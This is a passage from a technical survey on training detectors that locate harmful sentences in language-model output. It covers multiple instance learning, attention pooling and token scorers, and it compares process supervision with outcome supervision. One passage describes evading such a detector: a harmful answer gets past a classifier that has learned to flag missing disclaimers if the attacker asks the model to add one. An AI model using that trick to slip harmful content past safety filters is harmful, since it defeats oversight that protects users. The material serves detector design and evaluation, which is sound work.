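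One problem is that the weights in a response always add up to 1, so even in the student's harmless answer, some sentence must have the highest weight. If a response contains two equally dangerous instructions, each gets less weight than it would alone.

A part can also get a high weight because it is evidence against the label. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018) found that a detector of positive sentiment gave a high weight to the word "disappointing", because the word was evidence that a text wasn't positive. A harm detector might likewise give its highest weight to an apology or a warning.

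Attention can be misleading even when the network pools part scores instead of representations. Suppose one sentence in a harmless response wrongly scores 0.90. Training can fit the harmless label by lowering that sentence's weight and leaving its score high. Wang and colleagues found this in a recording without bus noise. Most of the weight went to moments with low bus scores, while other moments kept scores high enough to count as detections. A developer who used such part scores to block text would block harmless sentences in responses the system had correctly classified as harmless.

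### Looser assumptions for harder cases

The standard assumption suits a response with one dangerous instruction, whether or not a warning precedes it. It fits less well when harm comes from a combination of parts. In the burglary plan, words like "ladder" are harmless individually, but enough of them may amount to a plan. One way to allow for this is to call a response harmful only if at least *t* of its parts have some property. *Safe responses matter* (2026) uses a loose version of this idea. It calls an output harmful when "a sufficient number" of its tokens carry harmful signals, but its gated attention averages the tokens instead of counting them.

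Raff and Holt give a more general form, with several kinds of part and a minimum for each:

$$Y = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad c_1 \ge t_1, \; c_2 \ge t_2, \; \dots, \; c_K \ge t_K$$

Here *c*<sub>k</sub> is the number of parts of kind *k* and *t*<sub>k</sub> is the minimum required. This rule covers the earlier example of the cleaning guide, which is dangerous when at least one sentence adds the first product and at least one adds the second. Maximum pooling can't represent the rule if the network scores each sentence in isolation, because neither sentence should get a high score on its own.

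Language models allow a simpler solution. The classical theory treats the instances as unordered and independent, but a model's activations at each token also reflect the text before it. A scorer that reads those activations can give the second product a high score only when the first has already appeared, so the standard assumption holds. It also holds for the "food flavorings" attack if the prompt is included. In these cases the scorer locates the point where the harm begins, though the sentence it marks may be harmless on its own.

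Another variant assumes that the share of harmful parts is known. If raters had reported that a sixth of the example was harmful, training could compare the mean score of 0.27 with that share, 0.17, and mean pooling would be the right rule. This variant would suit a response whose harm builds up, such as a long text with a contemptuous tone, where no single sentence would justify the label. Safety datasets rarely record these shares, so developers have to guess them. One guess is unlikely to fit all responses, since the share is nearly half in FineHarm's harmful responses but a sixth in the example.

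Under the standard and threshold assumptions, adding text to a harmful response can never make it harmless, so neither assumption fits the earlier case of propaganda followed by a rebuttal. Ilse and colleagues mention "repulsion points", instances that always make a bag negative, as a possible extension for future work.

### Models that react to what is missing

A model can have a multiple instance design and still break the assumption behind it. Raff and Holt built artificial datasets to expose this. In their first test, positive bags contain one to four positive items, and every bag contains harmless filler. During training, each negative bag also contains a "poison" item that is very easy to recognize. In the test data, the poison item appears in the positive bags instead.

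A model that looks for positive items isn't affected by the move. But a model could also do perfectly in training by calling a bag positive whenever the poison is missing, and such a model would get every test bag wrong. Two further tests require two different kinds of item in a positive bag. One again moves a poison item, and the other greatly increases the number of items of a single kind in negative bags. The scores below are AUCs on test data, meaning the chance that a positive bag scores higher than a negative one:

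| Model | Any positive item | Two kinds, poison moved | Two kinds, counts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (maximum of part scores) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| MI-Net (pooled representations) | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL (a transformer) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL (a graph network) | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| CausalMIL (infers a label for each part) | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |

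The four models that scored 0.000 on the first test had all scored 1.000 in training. A fifth popular design, a Hopfield network, hardly learned even the training data. Maximum pooling passed, as its design guarantees, because the absence of an item can't raise a bag's maximum score. It failed when a positive bag needed two kinds of item, because it can't represent that requirement when it scores each item alone.

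In a safety dataset, the equivalent of the poison might be a disclaimer. If harmless answers about chemicals usually end with safety advice and harmful ones don't, a detector can learn to flag answers without it. An attacker could then get a dangerous answer past the detector by asking the model to add a disclaimer, while the detector would block the student's short answer for lacking one. Raff and Holt note that a similar trick, padding a malicious file with innocent content, has worked against commercial antivirus software.

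Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model is sound, since one older method in the study deliberately ignores the multiple instance assumption and still scored 0.998 on the first test. Maximum pooling's guarantee depends on scoring each part separately. With a language model's activations, the score at the last token can depend on whether a disclaimer came earlier, so even a detector with maximum pooling could learn to react to a missing disclaimer. Developers could check by moving disclaimers between harmless and harmful responses and seeing whether the scores change.

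### Early uses on words and tweets

Rei and Søgaard trained a network to classify sentences and then used its attention weights to label the words. They gave each word its own value between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so that a sentence could have several important words or none. They also added two small terms to the loss, one pulling the lowest value in each sentence towards 0 and the other pulling the highest towards the sentence's label. The second term is a form of the standard assumption.

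The network scored an F1 of 73.3 at finding words that signal uncertainty in scientific papers, such as "whether", close to the 79.1 of a network trained on labels for every word. It scored 28.3 against 34.8 on English learners' mistakes, and 19.2 against 37.0 on negative phrases in tweets. The method probably worked best on uncertainty because a fairly small set of words signals it almost everywhere. Dangerous instructions have no such vocabulary, so finding them is probably more like the other two tasks.

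Liu, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Instance Learning for Offensive Language Detection*, had a practical reason to use bag labels. Social media platforms already have records of banned users and reported threads, but these don't identify the offending sentence. Their model combines scores and representations in five steps:

1. BERT, a language model that encodes text, turns each sentence into a representation *h*<sub>i</sub>, and a final layer turns that into a raw score *z*<sub>i</sub>.
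2. A softmax over the raw scores gives the attention weights, so a sentence with a higher harm score always has a higher weight.
3. The weighted representations add up to one for the bag, which gets its own score.
4. The model moves each sentence's score part of the way towards the bag's score. How far depends on the bag, because a harmless bag should hold its sentences down while an offensive bag may contain harmless ones.
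5. The final verdict is 80% the bag's score and 20% the weighted average of the sentence scores.

The second step removes one of the problems with attention, since the weights and the scores can no longer disagree.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on two datasets. OLID-bags groups two to eight labeled tweets on similar topics. MINOR consists of tweets with their replies, and its test set has 1,501 hand-labeled tweets in 389 bags. The scores are F1, averaged over the offensive and harmless classes:

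| Method | OLID-bags, sentences | OLID-bags, bags | MINOR, sentences | MINOR, bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of sentence scores | 0.643 | 0.666 | 0.806 | 0.899 |
| Maximum of sentence scores | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.820 | 0.917 |
| Classifier trained on the joined text | 0.776 | 0.746 | 0.817 | 0.912 |
| Full model | 0.792 | 0.779 | 0.832 | 0.941 |
| Trained with sentence labels | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.845 | 0.944 |

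The full model, trained on bag labels alone, scored within about 0.01 of a model trained on every sentence label. Its sentence predictions conflicted with its bag prediction in 3.0% of bags, compared with 7.9% for an earlier hybrid method.

These results are encouraging, but the task was easy in ways that matter for long responses. Each bag's label followed the standard assumption by construction, and most tweets make sense on their own. Offensive tweets made up 40.5% of the tweets in offensive bags in OLID-bags and 53.7% in MINOR, so the models did not have to find one bad sentence among many. The most sobering result is in the third row of the table, where an ordinary classifier trained on whole bags of joined text and then applied to one sentence at a time located offensive sentences about as well as maximum pooling.

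### Token scores during generation

In *MIL-Decoding*, Zhang and Wan (2023) used token scores to change what a model writes. They trained a small recurrent network on about 2 million nontoxic and 250,000 toxic online comments, each with one label. The network reads the comment in both directions and gives each token a toxicity score, and a second recurrent network combines the scores into a prediction for the whole comment.

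At each step of generation, GPT-2 proposes its most likely next tokens. The scorer adds each candidate to the text so far and rates it in that context. After setting very low ratings to zero, MIL-Decoding turns the ratings into a distribution and subtracts it from GPT-2's own:

$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(P_{\text{GPT-2}} - 2.5 \, P_{\text{toxic}}\big)$$

Zhang and Wan tested this on 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each. Their method reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 35% with GPT-2 alone to 7%, compared with 14% for DExperts, which steers GPT-2 with two other language models. Their method was about seven times as fast as DExperts, but more than five times slower than GPT-2 alone. They also report that GPT-2's worst continuation per prompt had an average toxicity of 0.81, but this and the 35% can't both be right. If the worst continuation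 scored below the toxicity cutoff of 0.5 for 65% of prompts, the average could be at most about 0.68.

Human ratings agree in direction with the 35% and 7% figures, so the improvement itself is probably real. On a scale from 0 to 2, people rated the toxicity of GPT-2's text at 0.52, DExperts' at 0.16 and MIL-Decoding's at 0.09. Fluency fell from 3.76 to 3.25 out of 5. In one example, MIL-Decoding avoided an insult by choosing a word that made no sense in the sentence.

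Zhang and Wan didn't compare their token scores with human highlights. In their own example, harmless words next to an insult also scored above zero, and so did "ucker", a fragment of the name Tucker, probably because it often appears in swear words. This may not matter much when a model is choosing among candidates for the same position, since the surrounding text raises all their scores together, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to delete only the toxic words.

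### Hallucinated tokens in short answers

More recent work applies the same idea to hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) describes HaMI, a two-layer probe that scores each token. GPT-4.1 labels each answer as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with a reference answer.

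HaMI uses top-K pooling, with *K* equal to a tenth of the answer's tokens, rounded down, plus one. Its main loss is

$$L = 1 - \bar{p}_{\text{top-}K}(\text{hallucinated answer}) + \bar{p}_{\text{top-}K}(\text{correct answer})$$

where *p̄* is the mean score of the *K* highest-scoring tokens. Training therefore raises the most suspicious tokens in wrong answers and lowers the most suspicious tokens in correct ones, which are the likeliest source of false alarms. A second term penalizes large differences between the scores of neighboring tokens, which makes some spillover deliberate.

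Niu and colleagues trained HaMI on about 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using answers from three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. With activations alone, HaMI reached AUCs of 0.765 to 0.883 on whole answers. Its AUC was on average 0.02 higher than that of SAPLMA, an established probe that reads only the last token, and it was higher in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

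The full version of HaMI scored between 0.774 and 0.903. It samples several answers to the same question and scales up the activations when more of the answers agree in meaning. But the scaling factor is the same for every token in an answer, so it adds information about the whole answer, not about where the mistake is.

Niu and colleagues also tried reading only the last token, keeping everything else in HaMI the same. Choosing tokens adaptively raised the AUC by 0.007 to 0.030 over this version on the four combinations they tested. The small gain isn't surprising, because the answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, and the activations at the last token can summarize an answer that short. Because the answers were so short, HaMI also usually had to pick just two tokens. The tokens it picked in the published example were sensible, but the main results measure only whether it classified whole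 answers correctly.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026) ran a better test in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* by including longer answers, of up to 1,024 tokens, and found larger gains over probes that read a fixed position. They also explained why mean pooling does badly when few tokens matter. Under their assumptions, if only *s* of *T* tokens carry a signal, the squared size of the gradient with maximum pooling is on the order of (*T*/*s*)² times that with mean pooling. For ten informative tokens in a thousand, that factor is about 10,000.

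Their detector needs no repeated questions and does about as well as the full HaMI on short answers, but it doesn't produce token scores. It takes the maximum of each internal feature separately, so one feature may come from the third token and another from the ninetieth, and the verdict doesn't correspond to any single token. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores tokens without using multiple instance learning. A critic model marks the hallucinated passages several times, and the detector trains on the resulting token labels.

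## When labels on whole responses are enough to find the harmful part

Suppose every harmful response in a dataset opens with "Of course, I'd be glad to explain" and no harmless response does. With maximum pooling, a scorer that gives the dangerous instruction a 1 and everything else a 0 fits every label. So does a scorer that gives the opening a 1 and everything else, including the instruction, a 0. The developer can't tell these scorers apart by collecting more responses from the same source. Training will produce whichever one the network learns more easily, which is probably the one that picks out the opening, because the opening's wording never changes and the instructions vary.

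In principle, one harmless response with the same opening rules out the second scorer, because a harmless label applies to every sentence in the response. If 1% of harmless responses have this opening, a developer needs about 300 harmless responses for a 95% chance of including one. In practice, one is not enough, because raters make mistakes and a network can treat a single exception as a labeling error.

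### The condition on the data

The example generalizes. Sort sentences into kinds, so that two sentences are of the same kind if the scorer has to give them the same score. Assume that the labels are correct, that the standard multiple instance assumption holds, and that the scorer can give each kind any score. The labels on whole responses then settle the score of every kind exactly when:

- every harmless kind of sentence appears in at least one harmless response;
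- every harmful kind appears in at least one response that contains no other harmful kind.

Both conditions are necessary. If a harmless kind never appears in a harmless response, a scorer can mark it as harmful without changing any verdict. It can also leave a harmful kind unmarked if that kind always appears alongside another harmful kind. Together, the conditions are sufficient. A scorer that gets every verdict right must score each harmless kind 0, because that kind appears in a harmless response. It must also mark each harmful kind, because some harmful response contains no other harmful kind.

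*Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) gives the most extreme case in which bag labels fail. If every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, all the bags are labeled positive, so the labels carry no information about which instances are positive.

Safety data often nearly violate the first condition. If most harmless responses in a dataset are refusals, as they can be in preference pairs, then friendly openings, numbered steps and chemical background all occur mainly in harmful responses. To distinguish these features from the harmful parts, the dataset needs harmless responses that answer sensitive questions, like the one the chemistry student should get. FineHarm's consistency check probably discarded many of these.

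The second condition is also doubtful, since FineHarm's harmful responses contain about ten harmful sentences each, and some kinds of harmful sentence may never appear alone. This matters less for a detector that only has to stop the response, because it can stop at any harmful sentence it detects, although that may be late.

Context makes the first condition harder to meet. A scorer that reads a language model's activations also has access to the prompt, so the same greeting gives it a different input after a student's chemistry question than after a request for a weapon. A harmless answer to the student is therefore only indirect evidence about the greeting after the weapon request. Direct evidence would come from responses that warmly accept a dangerous-sounding request but contain nothing harmful. The answer to the student still provides some evidence, because networks tend to treat similar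 inputs alike.

A lemma in *LadderMIL* (2025) puts a related restriction on the model. When a part's score also uses information from other parts, the labels of the parts are learnable only if every rule built from that outside information is one the part alone could support. A scorer that scores the second cleaning product as dangerous only because of the first violates this restriction. So the context that lets a scorer handle combinations of sentences also weakens the case for trusting its scores for individual sentences.

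### Why accuracy on whole responses is not enough

The scorer that flags the stock opening classifies every response correctly but finds none of the harmful sentences. Testing it on new responses from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because the stock opening would again appear in all the harmful responses and no others.

When a response contains several harmful sentences, a scorer can miss some of them and still flag the response. Suppose a response has ten harmful sentences and the scorer catches each one independently with probability 0.5. It will miss all ten only once in 1,024 cases. On such responses, a developer who checked only the response-level verdicts would measure 99.9% recall, even though the scorer misses half of the harmful sentences.

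Good accuracy on sentences doesn't guarantee good accuracy on responses either. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, independently, maximum pooling flags 45% of harmless sixty-sentence responses. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) points out that the best classifier for bags is therefore often not the best one for instances.

Harmless responses are the exception, because a detector with maximum pooling lets a response through only if no sentence in it crosses the threshold. So a low false-alarm rate on harmless responses also holds for their sentences, as long as the test responses resemble the ones users will get. The stock-opening scorer doesn't meet this condition, so it would block the student despite raising no false alarms on its own test data.

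### How many labeled responses the theory requires

The earliest general guarantee is a theorem that Blum and Kalai proved in 1998 and Sabato and Tishby restate. If the parts of a bag are independent draws from one distribution, learning from bags is as easy as learning from single parts with one-sided label noise.

To see why, take one random sentence from each response and give it the response's label. A harmful sentence always gets the right label. A harmless sentence gets the wrong one whenever any of the other *n* − 1 sentences is harmful, which has probability

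$$1 - (1-q)^{\,n-1}$$

where *q* is the chance that a sentence is harmful. Because of independence, this probability is the same for every harmless sentence. Harmful sentences then stand out as the ones that have a harmful label every time. Independence also guarantees both conditions on the data, because any sentence will sometimes land among harmless ones.

The contrast weakens as responses get longer. If *q* is 5%, harmless sentences are labeled harmful 23% of the time in six-sentence responses and 95% of the time in sixty-sentence responses. Real sentences also aren't independent, so an opening that always precedes a dangerous instruction is labeled harmful every time, just as the instruction is.

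Sabato and Tishby drop the independence assumption and allow any distribution over bags. They find that the number of labeled bags needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the largest bag. The argument is a count. Let *d* be the scorer's VC dimension, the largest number of parts that it could label in every possible way. The verdicts on *m* responses of *r* parts each depend only on the scores of the *mr* parts, and a standard result says that the scorer can label those parts in at most (*emr*/*d*)<sup>*d*</sup> ways. To fit every possible set of verdicts on the *m* responses, it would need 2<sup>*m*</sup> ways, so

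$$2^m \le \left(\frac{emr}{d}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m \le d \log_2 \frac{emr}{d}$$

The size *r* appears only inside the logarithm, so for the same kind of scorer, responses of 1,000 parts need at most about three times as many labels as responses of ten.

The guarantee covers only verdicts on future bags from the same distribution. Sabato and Tishby don't try to classify single instances, and they say it isn't possible in general. Their result implies that long responses are no great obstacle to training a good classifier of whole responses, but whether the classifier reacts to the right sentence still depends on the two conditions.

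### When a total reward is as good as a reward for each step

Reinforcement learning researchers study a similar problem. A learner can be trained with outcome supervision, which provides only the result of a finished sequence of steps, or with process supervision, which provides a reward for each step. Many researchers had assumed that outcome supervision needs far more data than process supervision when sequences are long.

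Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. Their learner has *N* recorded sequences of *L* steps, each with a total reward *R* that is the sum of unknown step rewards. It picks the reward model *r̂* whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals, by minimizing

$$\sum_{\text{sequences}} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{L} \hat r(s_t, a_t) - R \Big)^2$$

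Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step *t* and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the action taken there. For text, the situation can be everything written so far and the action the next sentence. The learner then uses *r̂* as if someone had labeled the steps. For any policy π, meaning any rule for choosing the next action, the error in its estimated average reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

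$$L^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward models. Keeping the error fixed therefore requires a number of sequences that grows as *L*³, which is polynomial and not exponential.

The coverage condition is expressed through *C*, the largest ratio, over all steps, between how often π takes an action in a given situation and how often the recorded data contain that action in the same situation. If π does something that never occurs in the data, *C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. *C* improves on earlier work by comparing single steps instead of whole sequences. For example, a task might have twenty steps with two options each, where the choices in the data are random and π always picks the same option. If the situation depends only on the step number, *C* is 2, while the same ratio for whole sequences is 2<sup>20</sup>,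 or about a million.

Single steps are enough because sequences that pass through the same situation combine different beginnings with different endings. If the learned rewards for the beginnings were wrong by varying amounts, some totals would be wrong.

Coverage also rules out the stock opening as the harmful part. A learner can estimate the reward of a policy that writes the friendly opening and then something harmless only if the data include responses that follow this pattern. The same responses distinguish the opening from the harmful part in multiple instance learning.

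Safety labels can fit this framework even though they are verdicts rather than totals. If the step where harm begins has a reward of 1 and every other step has 0, the sum equals the verdict, as long as later text can't undo the harm. Jia and colleagues also extend the theorem to learning from pairwise preferences, including DPO, though the bound then grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

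### What the theorem leaves open about location

The guarantee is about a policy's average reward, which can be accurate even when the step rewards are not. Jia and colleagues note that large errors of opposite sign can cancel within a sequence. If every response has a greeting and a closing line, a reward model could add 5 to the greeting's reward and subtract 5 from the closing line's without changing any total.

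A subtler version matters more for locating harm. Let *V*<sub>t</sub> again be the probability, after *t* sentences, that the finished response will be harmful. Then

$$V_0 + (V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_n - V_{n-1}) = V_n$$

and *V*<sub>n</sub> is just the verdict, 1 or 0. Scoring each sentence by how much it raised the forecast, with *V*<sub>0</sub> added to the first sentence, therefore reproduces every label exactly. So does giving a 1 to the dangerous instruction alone. One solution locates the earlier choice and the other the onset, and the totals can't decide between them. A developer has to make that decision through the design of the scorer.

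The difference between the two solutions matters for a detector that has to stop at the onset, but it may not matter for training a policy. Jia and colleagues prove that using such increases as step rewards (the advantage function, in their terms) leads to the same best policy as using the true rewards. Using the forecast itself can lead to a worse policy.

The coverage condition is also much harder to meet for language models than in the twenty-step example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the situation is all the text so far, the last situation contains almost the whole sequence. Covering single steps then means covering whole responses, and *C* can grow exponentially with length. Process supervision faces the same difficulty in this kind of analysis, so the theorem still implies no special disadvantage for outcome supervision, but it no longer shows that a realistic number of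 responses is enough. Real networks generalize across similar texts, which probably helps a great deal, but the theorem doesn't measure how much.

The results also change somewhat when the learner collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that again needs a number of sequences polynomial in length, if some fixed distribution covers everything that the candidate policies might do. But learning from outcome rewards can be hard even when sequences are short. They construct a two-step problem where it requires a number of samples exponential in *d*, the dimension of the reward function. With a reward for each step, about *d*² samples are enough at a fixed accuracy, because each step's reward has a simple form that a learner can exploit. Adding the two rewards together hides that form.

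### The two "Horizon" papers

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a lower bound that seems to point the other way. Take two hypotheses that differ only at step *t*, for example that the step was valid or that it contained an error. Everything after *t* works the same way under both. To tell the hypotheses apart from final outcomes, with total error at most ε, a learner needs at least

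$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,L-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, as long as the signal is weak enough that η<sup>*L*−*t*</sup>Δ² is at most 1. Δ² measures how different the hypotheses look at step *t*, and η is the largest share of that difference that can survive one further step. If η is below 1, the requirement grows exponentially with the distance to the end. With Δ² = 0.1 and a million outcomes, a learner can judge steps up to about 110 from the end when η is 0.9, but only about 32 when η is 0.7.

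Sampling more continuations from the same point helps little if they resemble each other. Emadi calculates that when their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations are equivalent to only five independent ones. Intermediate checks help much more, because the signal only has to last until the next check. For safety data, a check could be a judgment of the response so far, like those used for SingStreamBench.

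The proof depends on three assumptions:

1. The steps form a Markov chain on some abstract state, so that the next state depends only on the current one.
2. Each step blurs the difference between states, which is what η < 1 means.
3. The test uses only the final outcomes and not the text.

The second assumption is plausible for mathematical reasoning, where a later step can repair an error or ruin a correct start. But a dangerous instruction stays in the response whatever follows it, and its effect on the label fades only if other sentences would have made the response harmful anyway. Suppose a response has *n* sentences, and each one after the first is harmful independently with probability *p*. If the first sentence is harmful, the response is always labelled harmful. If the first sentence is harmless, the response is labelled harmful with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so the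 gap is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With sixty sentences and *p* = 1/60, the gap is 37 percentage points, which is easy to detect. With *p* = 1/2, the gap after twenty further sentences is about one in a million. The exponential barrier is therefore a problem mainly for responses with many harmful sentences. In those responses, finding the first harmful sentence matters for a streaming detector, but finding every one matters less.

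The third assumption is less realistic. A developer who trains a scorer has the text of every response and can compare responses that share a sentence. The scorer can also attribute a label to a later sentence that it already scores as harmful, which removes some of the masking. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply directly to such a scorer.

Guo (2026) states in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that learning to verify chains of *n* steps takes about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples from final answers as from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for twenty steps. The claim requires "chain non-redundancy", meaning that two models can give the same distribution of final answers while differing in their intermediate steps.

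The printed proof doesn't establish this ratio. In the appendix, the number of examples needed is proportional to *n* log(1/δ)/δ with step labels and to *n*/δ with final answers, where δ is the target error. Dividing one by the other cancels *n*, and step labels end up needing slightly more examples. The two bounds in the main text don't imply the ratio either, since they differ only by a logarithmic factor. The thesis also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on the MATH benchmark, against a predicted 5.4, or 4.1 after adjusting for wrong step labels. This is useful evidence that step labels save data in mathematics, but the ratio was measured at only one average chain length, so it can't confirm a formula for all lengths.

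### Whether the results conflict

These results don't contradict Jia and colleagues' result, even if the *n*/ln *n* ratio turns out to be right. That ratio is smaller than *n*, so it fits within the polynomial factor that Jia and colleagues allow. Emadi places the exponential bound outside their setting, because coverage gets exponentially worse with length in the case where that bound applies.

The goals also differ, since Jia and colleagues want to estimate how good a policy is, while Emadi wants to judge a particular step. If a step's effect on the outcome has almost vanished, nobody can judge the step from outcomes, but misjudging it also adds little error to an estimate of the average outcome. A developer could therefore train a good policy from response-level labels and still be unable to reliably locate the harmful parts of a response.

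| Assumption | Result that needs it | Whether safety data meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts are independent | Blum and Kalai | No, since each sentence follows from the ones before |
| Future responses resemble the labeled ones | Sabato and Tishby | Only until the users, the attackers or the model change |
| The label is a sum of step rewards | Jia and colleagues | Yes for the onset, if harm can't be undone |
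| The data cover each step a new policy might take | Jia and colleagues | Poorly for tokens; better if harmful and harmless responses share openings |
| Each step blurs the signal | Emadi | Slightly if harm is rare, strongly if it is common |
| The test uses outcomes only | Emadi | No, since the text is available |
| Different steps can lead to the same answer | Guo | Probably |

Developers have most control over coverage. They can't make sentences independent, but they can collect or generate harmless responses that begin like harmful ones.

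### FRACTAL's tests on six datasets

The broadest measurements of how well this works on text come from Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *FRACTAL*. They train a small network on sentence embeddings in three stages:

1. They fit pooled sentence scores to the response labels. The pooling rule is the maximum, minimum or mean, depending on the task. The mean makes it a case of learning from label proportions, where a label gives the share of positive parts.
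2. They add priors, which are rough guesses about individual sentences. One prior is the similarity between a sentence and the question or source document. Another is whether two sentences are similar enough to deserve the same label. For one summarization dataset they also use a separate model's judgment of whether the source supports the sentence.
3. Where the responses have labels of their own, and not just preferences, they turn the scores into sentence labels that agree with the response label, and retrain on those. With maximum pooling, every sentence in a negative response gets a 0. In a positive response, each sentence that the network considers likely positive gets a 1, and if there is none, the top-scoring sentence does.

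Makhija and colleagues summarize the results as up to 93% of fully supervised performance with around 10% of the gold labels. Each training response has one label for the whole response, while the supervised model has one for every sentence. This reduces the number of labels to between 10% and 25% of the supervised model's, depending on the dataset. The method still needs a label on every response, and it needs the priors.

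The 93% is a ratio of two AUCs, 0.687 and 0.734, on a dataset about finding the sentences that answer a question. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, a fairer comparison is how much of the improvement over chance the method recovers. That is 80% on this dataset. The table gives the AUCs for sentences on five of the datasets:

| Dataset and target | Best off-the-shelf score | Response labels only | Full FRACTAL | Sentence labels |
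|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA: sentences with the answer | 0.631 | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| QA-Feedback: irrelevant or repetitive sentences | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.537 | 0.652 |
| WikiCatSum: unsupported sentences | 0.639 | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.831 |
| AquaMuSe: unsupported sentences | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.878 |
| PRM800K: wrong steps in mathematics | 0.510 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.652 |

Response labels alone did no better than chance on WikiCatSum and barely better on QA-Feedback, where the labels were only preferences between two responses. On both datasets, full FRACTAL performed almost the same as a score that used no training labels. Response labels helped most on MultiSpanQA and PRM800K, the step-labeled data from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Even on PRM800K, full FRACTAL achieved only about 60% of the supervised model's improvement over chance. On the sixth dataset, FiRA, which has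 graded relevance scores, full FRACTAL's average error was 0.293, compared with 0.283 for the supervised model and 0.304 for response labels alone.

Fitting pooled scores beat training a classifier on whole responses and applying it to single sentences, by between 0.02 and 0.08, on all four of the tabulated datasets where Makhija and colleagues tried both. On PRM800K, a model trained with the inferred scores reached 24.17% accuracy on final answers, compared with 18.93% for one trained on response-level rewards.

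None of the six datasets concerns harm. A developer adapting the method to harm would need a prior for it, and the obvious candidate is an existing harm classifier applied to one sentence at a time. The classifier's false alarms, such as flagging a harmless sentence for its chemical vocabulary, would then carry over into the scores that are supposed to correct them.

### Tests on toxic and offensive text

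Two of the comparisons with part-level labels concern harm, both in short posts. Pavlopoulos and colleagues, in their 2022 follow-up to the SemEval competition on toxic spans, trained classifiers on labels for whole comments and then extracted the words that led to each classification. These weakly supervised systems did worse than the best systems trained on highlighted words, but Pavlopoulos and colleagues still called them promising. The scores should be read with care, because a system that highlights nothing already scores fairly high on this data.

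The other comparison is the test of offensive-language detection from Liu and colleagues, where bag labels worked nearly as well as sentence labels.

Both tasks suit the method unusually well. An insult is often the only toxic word in a comment, and the words around it appear in many harmless comments, so both conditions on the data nearly hold. Many of the tweets in Liu and colleagues' bags came from different people, so they are closer to independent than the sentences of a single response. A dangerous instruction, by contrast, may consist entirely of ordinary words and follow an opening that the model uses whenever it complies. These results therefore probably overstate how well labels on whole responses would locate a dangerous instruction.

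## Process supervision: labels for each step from people, judge models and sampled continuations

When labels on whole responses aren't enough to identify the dangerous sentence, a developer can collect labels on individual sentences, which is called process supervision. These labels can come from people, from a language model acting as a judge, or from sampled continuations. Developers use them to train process reward models, which read a problem and a partial solution and score the latest step. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the finished solution. A streaming detector trained on labels for each token or sentence works similarly to a process reward model, but scores a partial response for harm.

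### Step labels from people

In the best-known experiment, from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label each step of model-written solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about eleven per solution.

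The training labels stop at the first mistake. If a solution is correct, step labels add nothing, because the label on the whole solution already implies that every step is right (unless the solution reached the right answer by bad reasoning). If a solution is wrong, step labels add where the first mistake is. The same asymmetry appears in multiple instance learning, and it suggests saving money on safety data by buying step labels mainly for harmful responses.

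To compare reward models, Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem from one fixed model, then checked the final answer of the solution each reward model scored highest. The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying its step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. One minus this product is the probability of at least one mistake, as in the noisy-or rule. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer among the samples. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

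This comparison didn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two models learned from different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, chosen at random, while the people labeling steps mostly saw convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the large process reward model labeled solutions to train smaller models. The small models all used the same solutions, with different labels. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Labels on whole solutions also worked noticeably better when they came from the large model than when they came from checking the final answer, because that check rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

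Labeling was about 2.6 times as data-efficient when it favored wrong solutions that a small reward model had rated highly. For harm, the equivalent would be to label harmful responses that the current detector misses and harmless ones that it flags.

Current models solve nearly all of MATH, so the 78.2% is only of historical interest, though researchers still use PRM800K to test other methods, including FRACTAL. Step labels also haven't always been better. Lightman and colleagues note that Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that process and outcome supervision worked about equally well on grade-school problems. Later theory has weakened the belief that outcome supervision must need far more data than process supervision. Developers have also looked for ways to get step labels without having people write them.

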